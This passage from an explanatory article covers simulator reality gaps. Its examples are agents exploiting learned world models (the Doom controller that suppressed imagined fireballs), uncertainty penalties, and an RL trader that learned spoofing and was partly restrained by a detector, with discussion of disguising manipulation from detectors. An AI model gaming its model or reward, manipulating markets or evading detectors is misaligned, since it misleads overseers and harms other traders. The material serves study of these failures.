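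*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Hwangbo and colleagues, redesigning the low-level controller so that the real motors behave more like the simulated ones. A humanoid using this controller walked without further training on the real robot. The method can work only within the motors' physical limits, such as their maximum torque.

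According to *Contact-UAN* (2026), a simple motor model may be enough for slow movements, but efficient running, jumping and landing need one that reproduces the forces accurately. Hwangbo and colleagues' method requires torque measurements, which many humanoids cannot provide reliably, so *Contact-UAN* proposes a way to learn the correction without them.

Developers often judge success by whether the robot completes the task and looks stable, as *AGILE* does. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a stricter check, in which developers score several policies both in simulation and on the robot, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the correlation is near 1, policies that score higher in simulation usually score higher on the robot too, but if it is near 0, developers have no reason to expect that improving the simulated score will improve the real one.

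The exploits in this section fail on the real robot, so engineers can start looking for the missing effect as soon as it falls. That is a large advantage over Millennium Challenge, where people still disagree about whether anything was wrong. But a fall reveals only the omissions that matter within seconds. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and heat among the effects that simulators often leave out, and a gait that slowly ruins a gearbox would look fine in a demonstration.

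## Agents trained inside a model they have learned

Golemo and colleagues used a neural network to correct a physics engine. A *world model* is a neural network that replaces the engine. It learns from recordings, each showing a situation, an action and what happened next, and then predicts the results of new actions. Nobody has to write equations, which helps with tasks that are hard to simulate by hand, such as folding a towel. But a world model has no written rules to read, so omissions are harder to find. If the floor was dry in every recording, the network has had no chance to learn about wet floors, though it will still make predictions about them.

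### A learned copy of a Doom level

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a game and then tested it in the original. The game was a level of Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player can step left, step right or stand still. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. An average above 750 over 100 games counted as solving the task.

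*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of the paper, describes a system with three parts. One network learned to compress each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model itself, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Both learned from 10,000 games of random play. The third part, the controller, chose each move using a simple formula with 1,088 adjustable numbers. An evolutionary search tried many controllers in the game simulated by the second network and favoured those that survived longest.

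In early experiments, the search found a controller whose movements stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear, which does not work in Doom. The controller's inputs included the world model's internal memory, as if a player could read the variables inside the game engine. The search could therefore find moves that pushed this memory into states where the model predicted no fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually fail in the real game because they depend on states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

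Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random. At each step the world model assigns probabilities to several possible continuations, and the program draws one. A setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, changes the odds. If the model gives continuation $k$ the probability $p_k$, the program draws it with a probability proportional to

$$p_k^{1/\tau}.$$

Suppose the model gives a monster a 10 per cent chance of firing at a temperature of $\tau = 1$. That chance drops to about 1 per cent at $\tau = 0.5$ and to less than one in a billion at $\tau = 0.1$. At $\tau = 1.3$ it rises to about 16 per cent. A higher temperature also adds more random variation to whichever continuation the program draws.

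Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations:

| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
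| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier result on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent was almost perfect in the imagined game and slightly worse than random play in the real one. The imagined monsters never fired at this setting, whatever the agent did, so it didn't need a trick to stop them. At higher temperatures they did fire, and an agent could stop them only by steering the model's memory precisely. Random variation at every step makes such steering unreliable, so a controller that dodges fireballs starts to score better than one that tries to prevent them. Jakobi's random variation between trials made his robots less likely to use unreliable details for much the same reason.

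At a temperature of 1.15, the agent survived longer in the real game than in the imagined one, because the imagined game was harder. At 1.30, the imagined fireballs moved so erratically that the agent sometimes died whatever it did. Good dodging made less difference to the score, so scores were less useful for finding better controllers. The resulting controller did worse in the real game on average than the one trained at 1.15, though its results varied much less.

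The imagined scores are no use for choosing the temperature. They fall steadily down the table, so a developer who relied on them would have picked 0.10, which produced the worst controller in the real game. Finding the best setting required testing in the real game. Randomness also couldn't have added fireballs if the recordings had never shown any, just as randomising a physics engine can't add a missing effect.

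A more accurate model would help, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that accuracy short of perfection leaves openings. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in the world and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ for what it can expect in the model. The paper calls the model exploitable if there are two policies with

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi),$$

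so that the model prefers the worse one. When an agent can choose from a large enough range of policies, such a pair always exists unless the model ranks every policy exactly as the world does, apart from trivial cases in which all policies score the same. The theorem doesn't say how large the mistake is or whether a search will find it. The paper therefore also works out a safe horizon, a length of plan short enough to keep exploitation within a chosen tolerance.

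### Penalising uncertain predictions

Raising the temperature makes the whole imagined game harder, including the parts the model predicts well, whereas an *uncertainty penalty* makes only the doubtful predictions less attractive. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, and Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, developed versions of this penalty at about the same time. Both groups studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't act in the real environment during training, so nothing corrects the model's errors.

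In MOPO, the planner replaces the reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ with

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets how much the error counts. An exploit usually promises a high reward in situations where the model is unreliable, so it loses much of its advantage.

With the right $u$ and $\lambda$, the penalised score is a lower bound on real performance. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the total reward of policy $\pi$ in the world and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ its total in the model, with each step's reward counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before ($\gamma$ is slightly below 1). At each step, the model may predict a next situation that is worth more than the one that would really follow. Call the difference $G(s,a)$. Yu and colleagues show that the model's overall mistake is the sum of these differences:

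$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \gamma\,\bar{\mathbb{E}}\left[G(s,a)\right].$$

Here $\bar{\mathbb{E}}$ adds up the steps of an imagined run, with the same discounting, and averages over runs. Now suppose that $u$ is never smaller than the true error in the model's predicted probabilities, and that no situation is worth more than $c$, whether in gains or losses. Then $G$ can't exceed $c\,u$. Setting $\lambda = \gamma c$ gives

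$$\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar{\mathbb{E}}\left[r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)\right].$$

A planner that maximises the right-hand side therefore raises a floor under its real performance.

The value of $\lambda$ in this proof is very conservative. If the maximum reward per step is 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, then $c = 100$ and $\lambda = 99$, so an estimated error of only 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.99, almost the whole maximum reward. Yu and colleagues let the user choose $\lambda$, which usually works better but gives up the strict guarantee.

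The planner doesn't know the true error either, so it needs a way to estimate $u$. The usual method is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, on the same recordings, with different random starting values and the data in a different order. Where there are many recordings, the models all have to fit the same facts and end up agreeing. Where there are few, each fills the gap in its own way. MOReL uses four models and measures the largest difference between any two of their predictions, $f_i$ and $f_j$:

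$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert.$$

In one method, an imagined run ends in a special state with a heavy penalty if the learned models' disagreement exceeds a threshold. MOPO's penalty is gradual, so an agent can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, says that MOPO-style methods also typically use disagreement to estimate uncertainty. In the original MOPO, each model predicted its own margin of error, and the planner used the largest. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

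Both teams tested their methods on simulated walking figures, using a physics engine in place of the real world. In one of MOPO's tests, the recordings showed a four-legged figure running straight ahead, and the agent had to make it run at an angle of 30 degrees. The recorded runs averaged 867 points on the new task. An agent trained in the learned models scored 14 without the penalty and 2,531 with it. But on one set of recordings of a hopping figure, the penalty cut the score from 56 to 24. Kidambi and colleagues found that unprotected agents in several tasks improved at first, then got worse after a few hundred rounds of training as they began to exploit the model. With MOReL, the predicted score never rose far above the true one.

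The penalty keeps an agent away from gaps in the data but doesn't fill them. When Kidambi and colleagues trained a four-legged figure on recordings of random movement, it scored about 1,000, compared with about 3,700 when the recordings came from a partly trained agent.

### How the penalty can reverse a choice

Suppose a warehouse robot can carry a box down a corridor it often uses or take a shortcut across a floor it has seldom crossed. Three models predict the total reward for each plan. The planner averages the predictions and, with $\lambda = 1$, subtracts the largest difference between them:

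| Plan | Three predictions | Average | Largest difference | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6.8, 7.0, 7.2 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Shortcut | 6, 9, 12 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Without the penalty, the robot takes the shortcut. With it, the corridor wins, and would do so for any $\lambda$ above about 0.36. If the plans are really worth 6.9 and 4, both penalised scores are below the true values, as a lower bound should be. (MOPO and MOReL assess the uncertainty at each step instead of for the whole plan, but the effect is the same.)

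Now suppose the robot has crossed the shortcut many times, always when it was dry, and today the floor is wet. The models predict 8.9, 9.0 and 9.1. The largest difference is 0.2, so the penalised score is 8.8 and the robot takes the shortcut. If it then slips and drops the box, the plan may really be worth 1. Increasing $\lambda$ would only make the shortcut look better relative to the corridor, because the models disagree less about the shortcut.

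### When all the models share a blind spot

The wet floor defeats the penalty because disagreement only measures errors that differ between models. Suppose model $i$ predicts the true value plus an error $b$ that all the models share and an error $e_i$ of its own. Then

$$f_i - f_j = e_i - e_j,$$

and the shared error disappears, however large it is. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a similar result for groups of AI judges, whose scores can't reveal an error they all share unless there is some outside reference. MOPO's proof is still correct, but it assumes that $u$ is at least as large as the true error, and here it isn't.

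In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested almost exactly this case in simulation. A small pusher moves a T-shaped block across a surface, and three world models predict the result from camera images. When they made the floor slippery, so that the block kept sliding, the error in its predicted position grew to 2.79 times its usual size, while the disagreement between the models fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of ordinary runs went off in only 2 per cent of the slippery ones. A change in the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised the disagreement more than any change in friction.

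The models received the pusher's speed directly as numbers. They used the images to find the block but didn't use how it had responded to earlier pushes, which would reveal a slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more varied ensemble to help, because all its members would fail to use the same evidence. They also found that the original, hand-built simulator left out friction between the pusher and the block, so that friction was missing from the training recordings and from the models trained on them.

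A simpler signal, the difference between the predicted and actual images, did react to the slippery floor and roughly doubled. A robot can use this signal to decide when to stop and replan, but only after it has acted, so the signal can't help a planner compare plans that haven't been carried out. The study covers one task and three lightly trained models, although the researchers found that a fully trained model released by others also failed to account for the block's response.

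Disagreement between predictors is especially likely to understate their error when they share parts. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a released world model for the ANYmal D robot, in which five predictors share 89 per cent of their parameters. Their squared error one step ahead was 174 times what their disagreement implied, so a typical error was about 13 times as large as implied. Five separately trained models gave better estimates of error, but these were still far too low.

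### Video world models for training robots

Given a camera image and a robot's planned movements, newer world models generate video of what the camera would see next. Another network classifies the generated video as a success or failure at the task, which determines the reward. Developers use this to improve robot policies that first learned by imitating human demonstrations. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which the model shows the gripper picking up an object that the real gripper would miss, so training rewards a movement that would fail. Each generated frame becomes an input for the next, so small errors grow. As training changes the policy, the robot also tries movements that are less and less like the recorded ones.

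Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often released models predict success for actions that fail. They altered the movements in successful demonstrations on a simulated robot, for example by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. On one set of tasks, the released model predicted success for 79 per cent of 484 confirmed failures, and it was no better than chance at scoring a success above a failure. On a real arm, a model trained further on successful demonstrations produced success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failures.

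Most of the training data shows one action in each situation, usually one that worked, so a model can fit the data without learning what a different action would have done. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the models on the movements they had altered, both failed and successful. One repaired model then made predictions that looked like success for only 10 of the 30 real failures. But a model that predicts failure for everything would also avoid mistaking failures for successes. On another set of simulated tasks, the released model predicted success for under 3 per cent of failures, but it also predicted failure for more than 99 per cent of successes. Better predictions did not make the simulated robot more successful at its tasks, although it already succeeded in about 97 per cent of them.

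The mistakes inflate the apparent success rates of bad policies most. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared the success rates predicted by video models with those in a conventional simulator. The line fitted to the results for a baseline model implies that a policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time in the simulator would be predicted to succeed about 18 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would be predicted to succeed 91 per cent of the time. The paper attributes the overestimate to "hallucinating completions on failed grasps". Its own model, trained on the results of alternative actions, cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

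*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) provides the best evidence that such errors harm training. It compared a policy trained in the original world model with one trained in a version repaired to tell the results of different actions apart. Each policy had 200 trials on a real robot, with the same object placements and an operator who did not know which policy was running. The policy trained in the original model succeeded in 46.0 per cent of trials, and the one trained in the repaired model succeeded in 76.5 per cent. On a two-step task with a cup and a banana, the rates were 14 and 62 per cent.

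Other teams compared their methods both with the starting policy and with an earlier way of training in a world model. Jiang and colleagues start many imagined runs close to the critical moment, so that errors have less time to build up, and update the world model with recordings of the improved policy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, use a modern relative of MOPO's penalty. They multiply the reward by $1 - \alpha H$, where $H$ is an estimate of how unrealistic the generated video is and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The real success rates were:

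| Study and robot | Starting policy | Earlier world-model training | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Franka arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, AgileX Piper arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, G1 robot | 67.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |

Even the earlier methods improved the real robots, so errors in the video models did not cancel all the benefit of training, whereas in the low-temperature Doom games they did. The improvement on the Piper arm was tiny, from 14 successes in 90 trials to 17. Chen and colleagues' whole gain was five successes in 40 trials, which could easily be luck. Jiang and colleagues also used a more accurate video model than the earlier method did, so their extra gain doesn't come only from how they trained the policy. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports a similar pattern on four real tasks. Training in an uncorrected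 world model added 8 percentage points to the starting policy's success rate, and training in a corrected one added 20.

Chen and colleagues' estimate of $H$ avoids part of the shared blind spot, because it comes from a network trained to compare generated videos with real recordings of the same movements. The strength of the penalty, $\alpha$, still needs tuning, like the temperature in Doom. Policies improved slowest with $\alpha = 0.1$ in all three sets of simulated tasks. A value of 0.3 worked best in two sets, and 1 worked best in the third, where the videos were least reliable. Too strong a penalty discards imagined experience that looks slightly wrong but is still useful.

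To measure the reality gap, these studies would also need each policy's imagined success rate, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's table. Developers more often check a world model on policies that were not trained inside it. *PlayWorld* (2026), for example, reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success across a varied group of policies. This is a good result for comparing existing policies, but a policy trained inside the model has had thousands of chances to find the model's errors. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends testing world models by training policies against them and checking whether the policies learn to use impossible contacts, visual glitches or mistakes about when a task is finished.

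## A simulated trader that learned to manipulate the market

An exploit learned in a simulated market can remain profitable in a real one, unlike a simulated gait that makes a real robot fall. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) rewarded a simulated trader for profit, and it learned spoofing, a form of market manipulation that is illegal in the United States. He then tried to train a trader that would avoid spoofing, with partial success.

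### How to mislead people who read an order book

Most exchanges keep a *limit order book*, a list of offers waiting for someone to accept them. A *limit order* states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, such as 100 shares to buy at no more than $99.98 each. It stays in the book until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. A trader can instead buy or sell immediately at the best price in the book.

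The book also hints at where the price is going. If it holds orders to buy $B$ shares and to sell $A$ shares, its imbalance is

$$I = \frac{B - A}{B + A}.$$

Some traders buy when the imbalance is high, because strong demand often comes before a price rise.

*Spoofing* means misleading such traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Suppose the book holds orders for 500 shares on each side, and a trader who already owns some shares adds orders to buy 2,500 more, slightly below the best current offer. The imbalance jumps from 0 to 0.71. Other traders raise their bids, and the spoofer sells to them at the higher price, then cancels the buy orders. Honest traders also cancel orders often, for example when news changes what a share is worth. Legality therefore depends on whether the trader meant to cancel from the start.

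### Byrd's market and what he rewarded

Byrd used ABIDES, an open-source agent-based model of a financial market. His market had 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation and 500 who bought or sold when the price differed from their own estimate of the share's value. Another 10 traders read the order book to predict the next price movement. Spoofing could directly mislead only these 10.

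The learning agent's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while those of the order-book readers took between 21 and 399 microseconds, at least 600 times as long. This speed advantage made it easier for the agent to cancel a misleading order before anyone accepted it.

The agent learned by *Q-learning*, which estimates the total future reward $Q_{sa}$ from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and updates that estimate after each result. It represented its situation as a set of yes-or-no answers, such as whether it held shares or had open orders. It could buy immediately, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell, cancel its open orders, replace them with orders nearer the new price, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss from each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. The reward didn't count other traders' losses, and the market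 had no regulator or fines.

Before training the agent, Byrd wrote two fixed policies using the same actions that the agent would have. The honest one made $517 a day and the spoofing one made $48,627. No single action amounted to spoofing, but he now knew that the agent could spoof profitably by taking the right actions in the right order.

Byrd first trained a restricted version that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. It made $405 a day and lost money on only 5 per cent of days. The unrestricted version learned to spoof. Its profit rose from $23,644 a day when Byrd let it place orders for 750 shares to $120,997 with 1,500, then fell to $61,764 with 2,500. The readers' losses rose with every increase in order size, even when the agent's own profit fell.

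Byrd's final comparison uses the 2,500-share result. The detector score, explained below, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the agent's orders resemble spoofing. Money is in dollars per simulated day:

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Average result of an order-book reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
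| Learner that cannot cancel orders | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learner guided by reweighted actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |
| Learner guided by scaled rewards | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |

The last column covers nine of the ten readers. Byrd lists the tenth, which was closest to the exchange and lost less, separately. Together the ten lost about $7 million a day to spoofing by the unrestricted learner, more than a hundred times what the learner gained. A misled reader overpays whoever is selling, so most of the money went to the thousand other traders.

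### Using a detector as a guide

To discourage spoofing, Byrd needed a program that could recognise it. He put a hand-written spoofing trader into the market, recorded everyone's orders and divided them into 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, of which 84,666 came from the spoofer. He then trained a neural network, $\Theta$, to distinguish the spoofer's sequences from the rest. For each action, the network was told only whether the trader was placing or cancelling an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. The same actions can be innocent in a different sequence. On about 520,000 sequences kept back for testing, the network raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

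One form of guidance reduces the reward. When the agent closes a profitable trade, the program replaces the profit $r$ with

$$r' = r\,\left[1 - \Theta(a_0{:}a_{19})\right],$$

where $a_0{:}a_{19}$ are its last 20 actions. A profit of $1,000 counts as only $100 if the detector's output is 0.9. This works only if the detector is very confident, because spoofing pays so much better than honest trading. Using the daily averages as a rough guide, a spoofer making $61,764 would still come out ahead of an honest trader making $517 unless the detector's output exceeded about 0.992.

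The second form acts earlier, when the agent chooses what to do. Byrd's learner normally picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q_{sa}}$, so it favours actions with high estimates but sometimes tries others. With guidance, the program adds each candidate action to the recent history, asks the detector how suspicious the result looks, and uses

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_{sa}\,[1-\Theta(a,\,a_0:a_{18})]}}{\sum_j e^{Q_{sj}\,[1-\Theta(j,\,a_0:a_{18})]}}.$$

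Suppose the agent values placing a misleading order at 2 and waiting at 1. Without guidance, it places the order 73 per cent of the time. If the detector gives the order a score of 0.9 and waiting a score of 0, that falls to 31 per cent. Even a score of 1 would not rule the order out, since the formula would only reduce its value to zero. The formula also wrongly makes an action with a negative estimate more likely, because it shrinks that estimate towards zero.

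Both guided agents had much lower detector scores than the unrestricted learner and made about a third as much profit. They also avoided its rare, enormous losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when someone accepted an order before the learner could cancel it.

### How much harm remained

Byrd concludes that the guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof. He defines spoofing as a high detector score, and by that definition he is right. But an ordinary trader that reads the order book still lost $84,000 to $86,000 a day against them, nearly fifty times as much as against the learner that could not spoof. Guidance removed almost nine-tenths of the harm done by the unrestricted learner, but some of the rest may be manipulation that the detector didn't recognise. Byrd doesn't report this. It is an inference from the table, and confirming it would require examining the agents' orders.

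Part of the harm could also come from spoofing that the detector did recognise, since a learner that spoofs only occasionally can still have a low average score. If the readers' losses rose in proportion to the score, scores of 0.043 and 0.072 would account for losses of about $45,000 and $74,000. These estimates are probably too high, because they are based on the readers' losses at the largest order size, while the unrestricted learner's score of 0.755 is an average over all sizes. Even so, they don't account for all of the harm.

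The detector did not receive order sizes, although Byrd's own tests with the hand-written spoofer showed that larger orders misled the readers more. It had also learned from variations on a single hand-written strategy. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only the behaviour it recognises.

An innocent explanation is also possible, because the readers might lose money even to a skilled but honest trader. They react to every visible order, whether or not its owner is sincere, and the guided agents could place visible buy orders while the restricted learner could not. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that displayed orders move the price in ABIDES even when the agent makes no trades. In the paper's own simulator, some scripted traders with legitimate aims also profited from such movements.

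A fairer comparison would use a learner that can place visible orders but has to leave them in the book long enough for other traders to accept them. If the readers lost about as much to this learner as to the guided agents, the guided agents' remaining profits would look more legitimate. If the readers lost only a few thousand dollars to it, the guided agents were probably still manipulating them.

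### Why a real trial need not expose the exploit

Byrd's simulator left out the law and everyone who might enforce it. It did record the readers' losses, so excluding them from the reward was a flaw in the goal rather than in the simulator. Once the law and its enforcers are included, the strategy becomes unacceptable but can still be profitable, which makes it a cost-shifting exploit.

Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded on his own, made $40 million by spoofing, according to *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* by Gu, Wang and colleagues. He placed $200 million worth of orders betting that the market would fall, and changed or cancelled them 19,000 times. Gu and colleagues write that spoofing remains widespread because it pays and intent is hard to prove. A firm that tested Byrd's unrestricted learner with real money might therefore see a profit and conclude that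 the simulator was right. The reality gap could be small when measured by the agent's earnings.

Byrd cites guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures market regulator, that reckless trading does not count as spoofing. He infers that a firm whose learning agent spoofs by accident may not be breaking current rules.

The traders who read the order book in Byrd's simulation could not stop trusting it, because he had fixed their strategies. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) used a different simulated market, where traders could either learn from the book or ignore it. Without a spoofer, learning from the book helped traders and made prices more accurate. With a spoofer, fewer traders used the book, which weakened the exploit, but some still did because it remained useful, so the market could still be manipulated. Spoofing also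 reduced the traders' total gains from trade.

Gu and colleagues found that spoofing was much less profitable and less harmful when a dealer kept many buy and sell offers close to the share's underlying value. The profits of Byrd's agent are therefore a poor guide to what it would make in a heavily traded stock.

### Putting the fine back

A direct remedy is to add the missing penalty to the simulator. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) adds such a penalty to a far simpler model, a small grid in which each square stands for a portfolio and the trader moves by buying or selling. A blocked square represents a lack of willing sellers, and the trader can move the block by manipulating the market. From one starting square, a manipulator reaches the goal in two moves, while an honest trader needs four.

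When every move cost 1, manipulation was among the best choices in most squares. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of a manipulative move to 4.53, it was no longer the best choice in any square. Reducing manipulation's chance of success discouraged it less, and it remained a best choice in some squares even when it succeeded only one time in ten.

The model included the manipulative moves and their effects from the start, and the researchers chose a grid where manipulation could be worthwhile. The experiment therefore tests incentives, whereas Byrd's agent had to assemble the manipulation from ordinary actions. Every manipulative move was also fined. If regulators caught only one in a hundred, the fine would have to be about 353 instead of 3.53 to deter a trader who cared about average profit equally well. In the mathematical model in Cartea (2020), an investor likewise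 spoofs less as the expected fine rises and stops altogether if it is high enough.

Byrd notes that the CFTC settled 16 spoofing cases in 2020, one of them for $920 million. But to set the right penalty in a simulator, a developer also has to know how many cases went undetected. If the penalty is too low, spoofing will still be profitable after the fines, and the agent will keep doing it.

### Detectors that an agent can learn to evade

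An agent penalized by a manipulation detector can improve its score by no longer manipulating or by manipulating in a way that the detector misses. Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, studied the second possibility. They used one network to make a manipulator's orders resemble those of a legitimate *market maker*, a dealer who continually offers both to buy and to sell. They used another network to tell the two apart, and a simulated market to test whether the altered orders still worked as manipulation. The altered orders came to resemble the market maker's. Wang and Wellman suggest using such examples to train detectors that are harder to fool.

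Byrd did not report that his guided agents learned this kind of disguise, but both of his formulas reward it. He suggests using several detectors as an improvement. As with the ensembles of world models, this helps only if the detectors miss different things, and detectors that all learned from the same hand-written spoofer might not.

Stricter detection can also flag honest traders. Nandi and colleagues found that an automated search could get past their written rules. A detector trained on similar behaviour caught all 2,400 sessions that the rules had missed, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker. Combining this detector with the others raised that number to 23 without catching any more manipulation.

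A group of agents could be even harder to detect. Warlick (2024), in *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, a student project that Byrd supervised, points out that cooperating agents can divide a suspicious sequence between them. A detector would then have to examine combinations of accounts, which quickly become too numerous to check. Warlick also replaced Byrd's table of estimates with a neural network. The new agent learned to spoof too, but it often learned to profit honestly instead, so rewarding profit in this market does not inevitably lead to spoofing.

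### Other manipulation that learning traders have found

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), the learner could choose the mood of social media posts about a stock, which a language model then wrote. Another simulated trader bought or sold according to the mood of the posts it read. The learner's reward was still its own return, and it had no information about what the mood setting meant. Its average profit rose by 50 per cent, from about $533 to $803 a day, when its posts reached the other trader.

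This is weaker evidence than the spoofing experiment. Results varied so much from day to day that, if the trials were independent, chance could easily produce a difference this large. The misled trader's losses grew by 14 per cent, but this was only about $2.50 a day, which can't account for most of the learner's extra profit. The rest of the market was replayed historical orders, which could not react to the learner's actions.

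Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, removed the other traders altogether and used a formula for the price. A purchase of $v$ units permanently raises the price by

$$f(v) = \theta\,v^{\delta},$$

with $\delta = 0.1$, and a sale lowers it in the same way. Twenty purchases of one unit therefore raise the price by $20\theta$, while one purchase of twenty units raises it by only about $1.35\theta$. An agent can push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything at once, which is profitable if the immediate cost of trading is low enough.

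The learner found a strategy of this kind after 500 practice rounds without being given the formula. When random price movements were moderate, it earned more than a method that was given the formula's general form but had to estimate its parameters from noisy data. The other method did better when the movements were small, and neither produced a reliable profit when they were large. Whether the strategy would work in a real market depends on what the formula leaves out. It would stop working if other traders noticed the pattern and stopped following the price. If they kept paying, it would profit at their expense.

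*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) also describes simulations in which several learners together pushed prices beyond the asset's true value and profited from traders who followed the trend. They did this without communicating, much as language models have fixed prices in simulated shops. Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because such algorithms, unlike human volunteers, don't know whether they are in an experiment. That removes one source of error, but the simulated trend-followers may still react differently from real ones.

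Unlike all these learners, traders based on language models have read about market rules before they place an order. Nandi and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordinary trading tasks in 1,680 short sessions. The only alerts were for orders that accidentally traded against the model's own earlier orders. Sonnet made such trades in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without controls, and in 2 of 30 when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy, it declined in all 240 rounds. But unlike Byrd's learner, neither model had been trained for profit in this market, and the alerts were based on the same written rules that the automated search had evaded.

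## Tax policy designed in a simulated economy

In the AI Economist, a research system from the software company Salesforce, a program sets income tax rates and simulated workers search for ways around them, much as Byrd's trader searched for profitable ways around the rules of a market. A government that adopted a tax schedule designed this way would be testing it on its citizens under conditions the simulator left out.

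### Two levels of learning

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a small world in which four workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and pays its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the worker's skill. Each worker learns to collect coins while avoiding labour, and values an extra coin less the more it already has. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year a planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year every worker gets an equal share of the revenue.

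The planner also learns from reward, which in the main experiments is the increase in

$$\text{equality} \times \text{productivity}.$$

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same number and 0 if one worker has them all. The planner sees what the workers earn and own, but not their skill or effort.

As the workers and the planner learn, each changes the problem the other faces. Workers who face high random taxes early in training can learn that work is never worthwhile, and the planner then learns from workers who do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the maximum rate from 10 to 100 per cent. The workers learned to specialise without being told to. The least skilled gathered materials and sold them to the most skilled, who built the houses.

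### The gain over Saez's formula

The main competitor was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate on the next coin earned at income $z$ to

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + \alpha(z)\,e(z)}.$$

Here $G$ is the weight that society gives to people earning more than $z$, and $\alpha$ grows with the number of people earning about $z$ relative to the number earning more. The elasticity, $e$, measures how strongly people's incomes respond when they keep more of what they earn. If $1-G$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 22 per cent, and an elasticity of 3 gives 8 per cent.

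In the 2020 experiments the learned planner beat this formula by 16 per cent on equality times productivity. Compared with no tax at all, it raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, which makes the product about 31 per cent higher. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, the later journal article, report smaller leads over Saez's formula on the same kind of map:

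| Measure | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Workers' wellbeing, weighted towards the poor | 8% | 2% |

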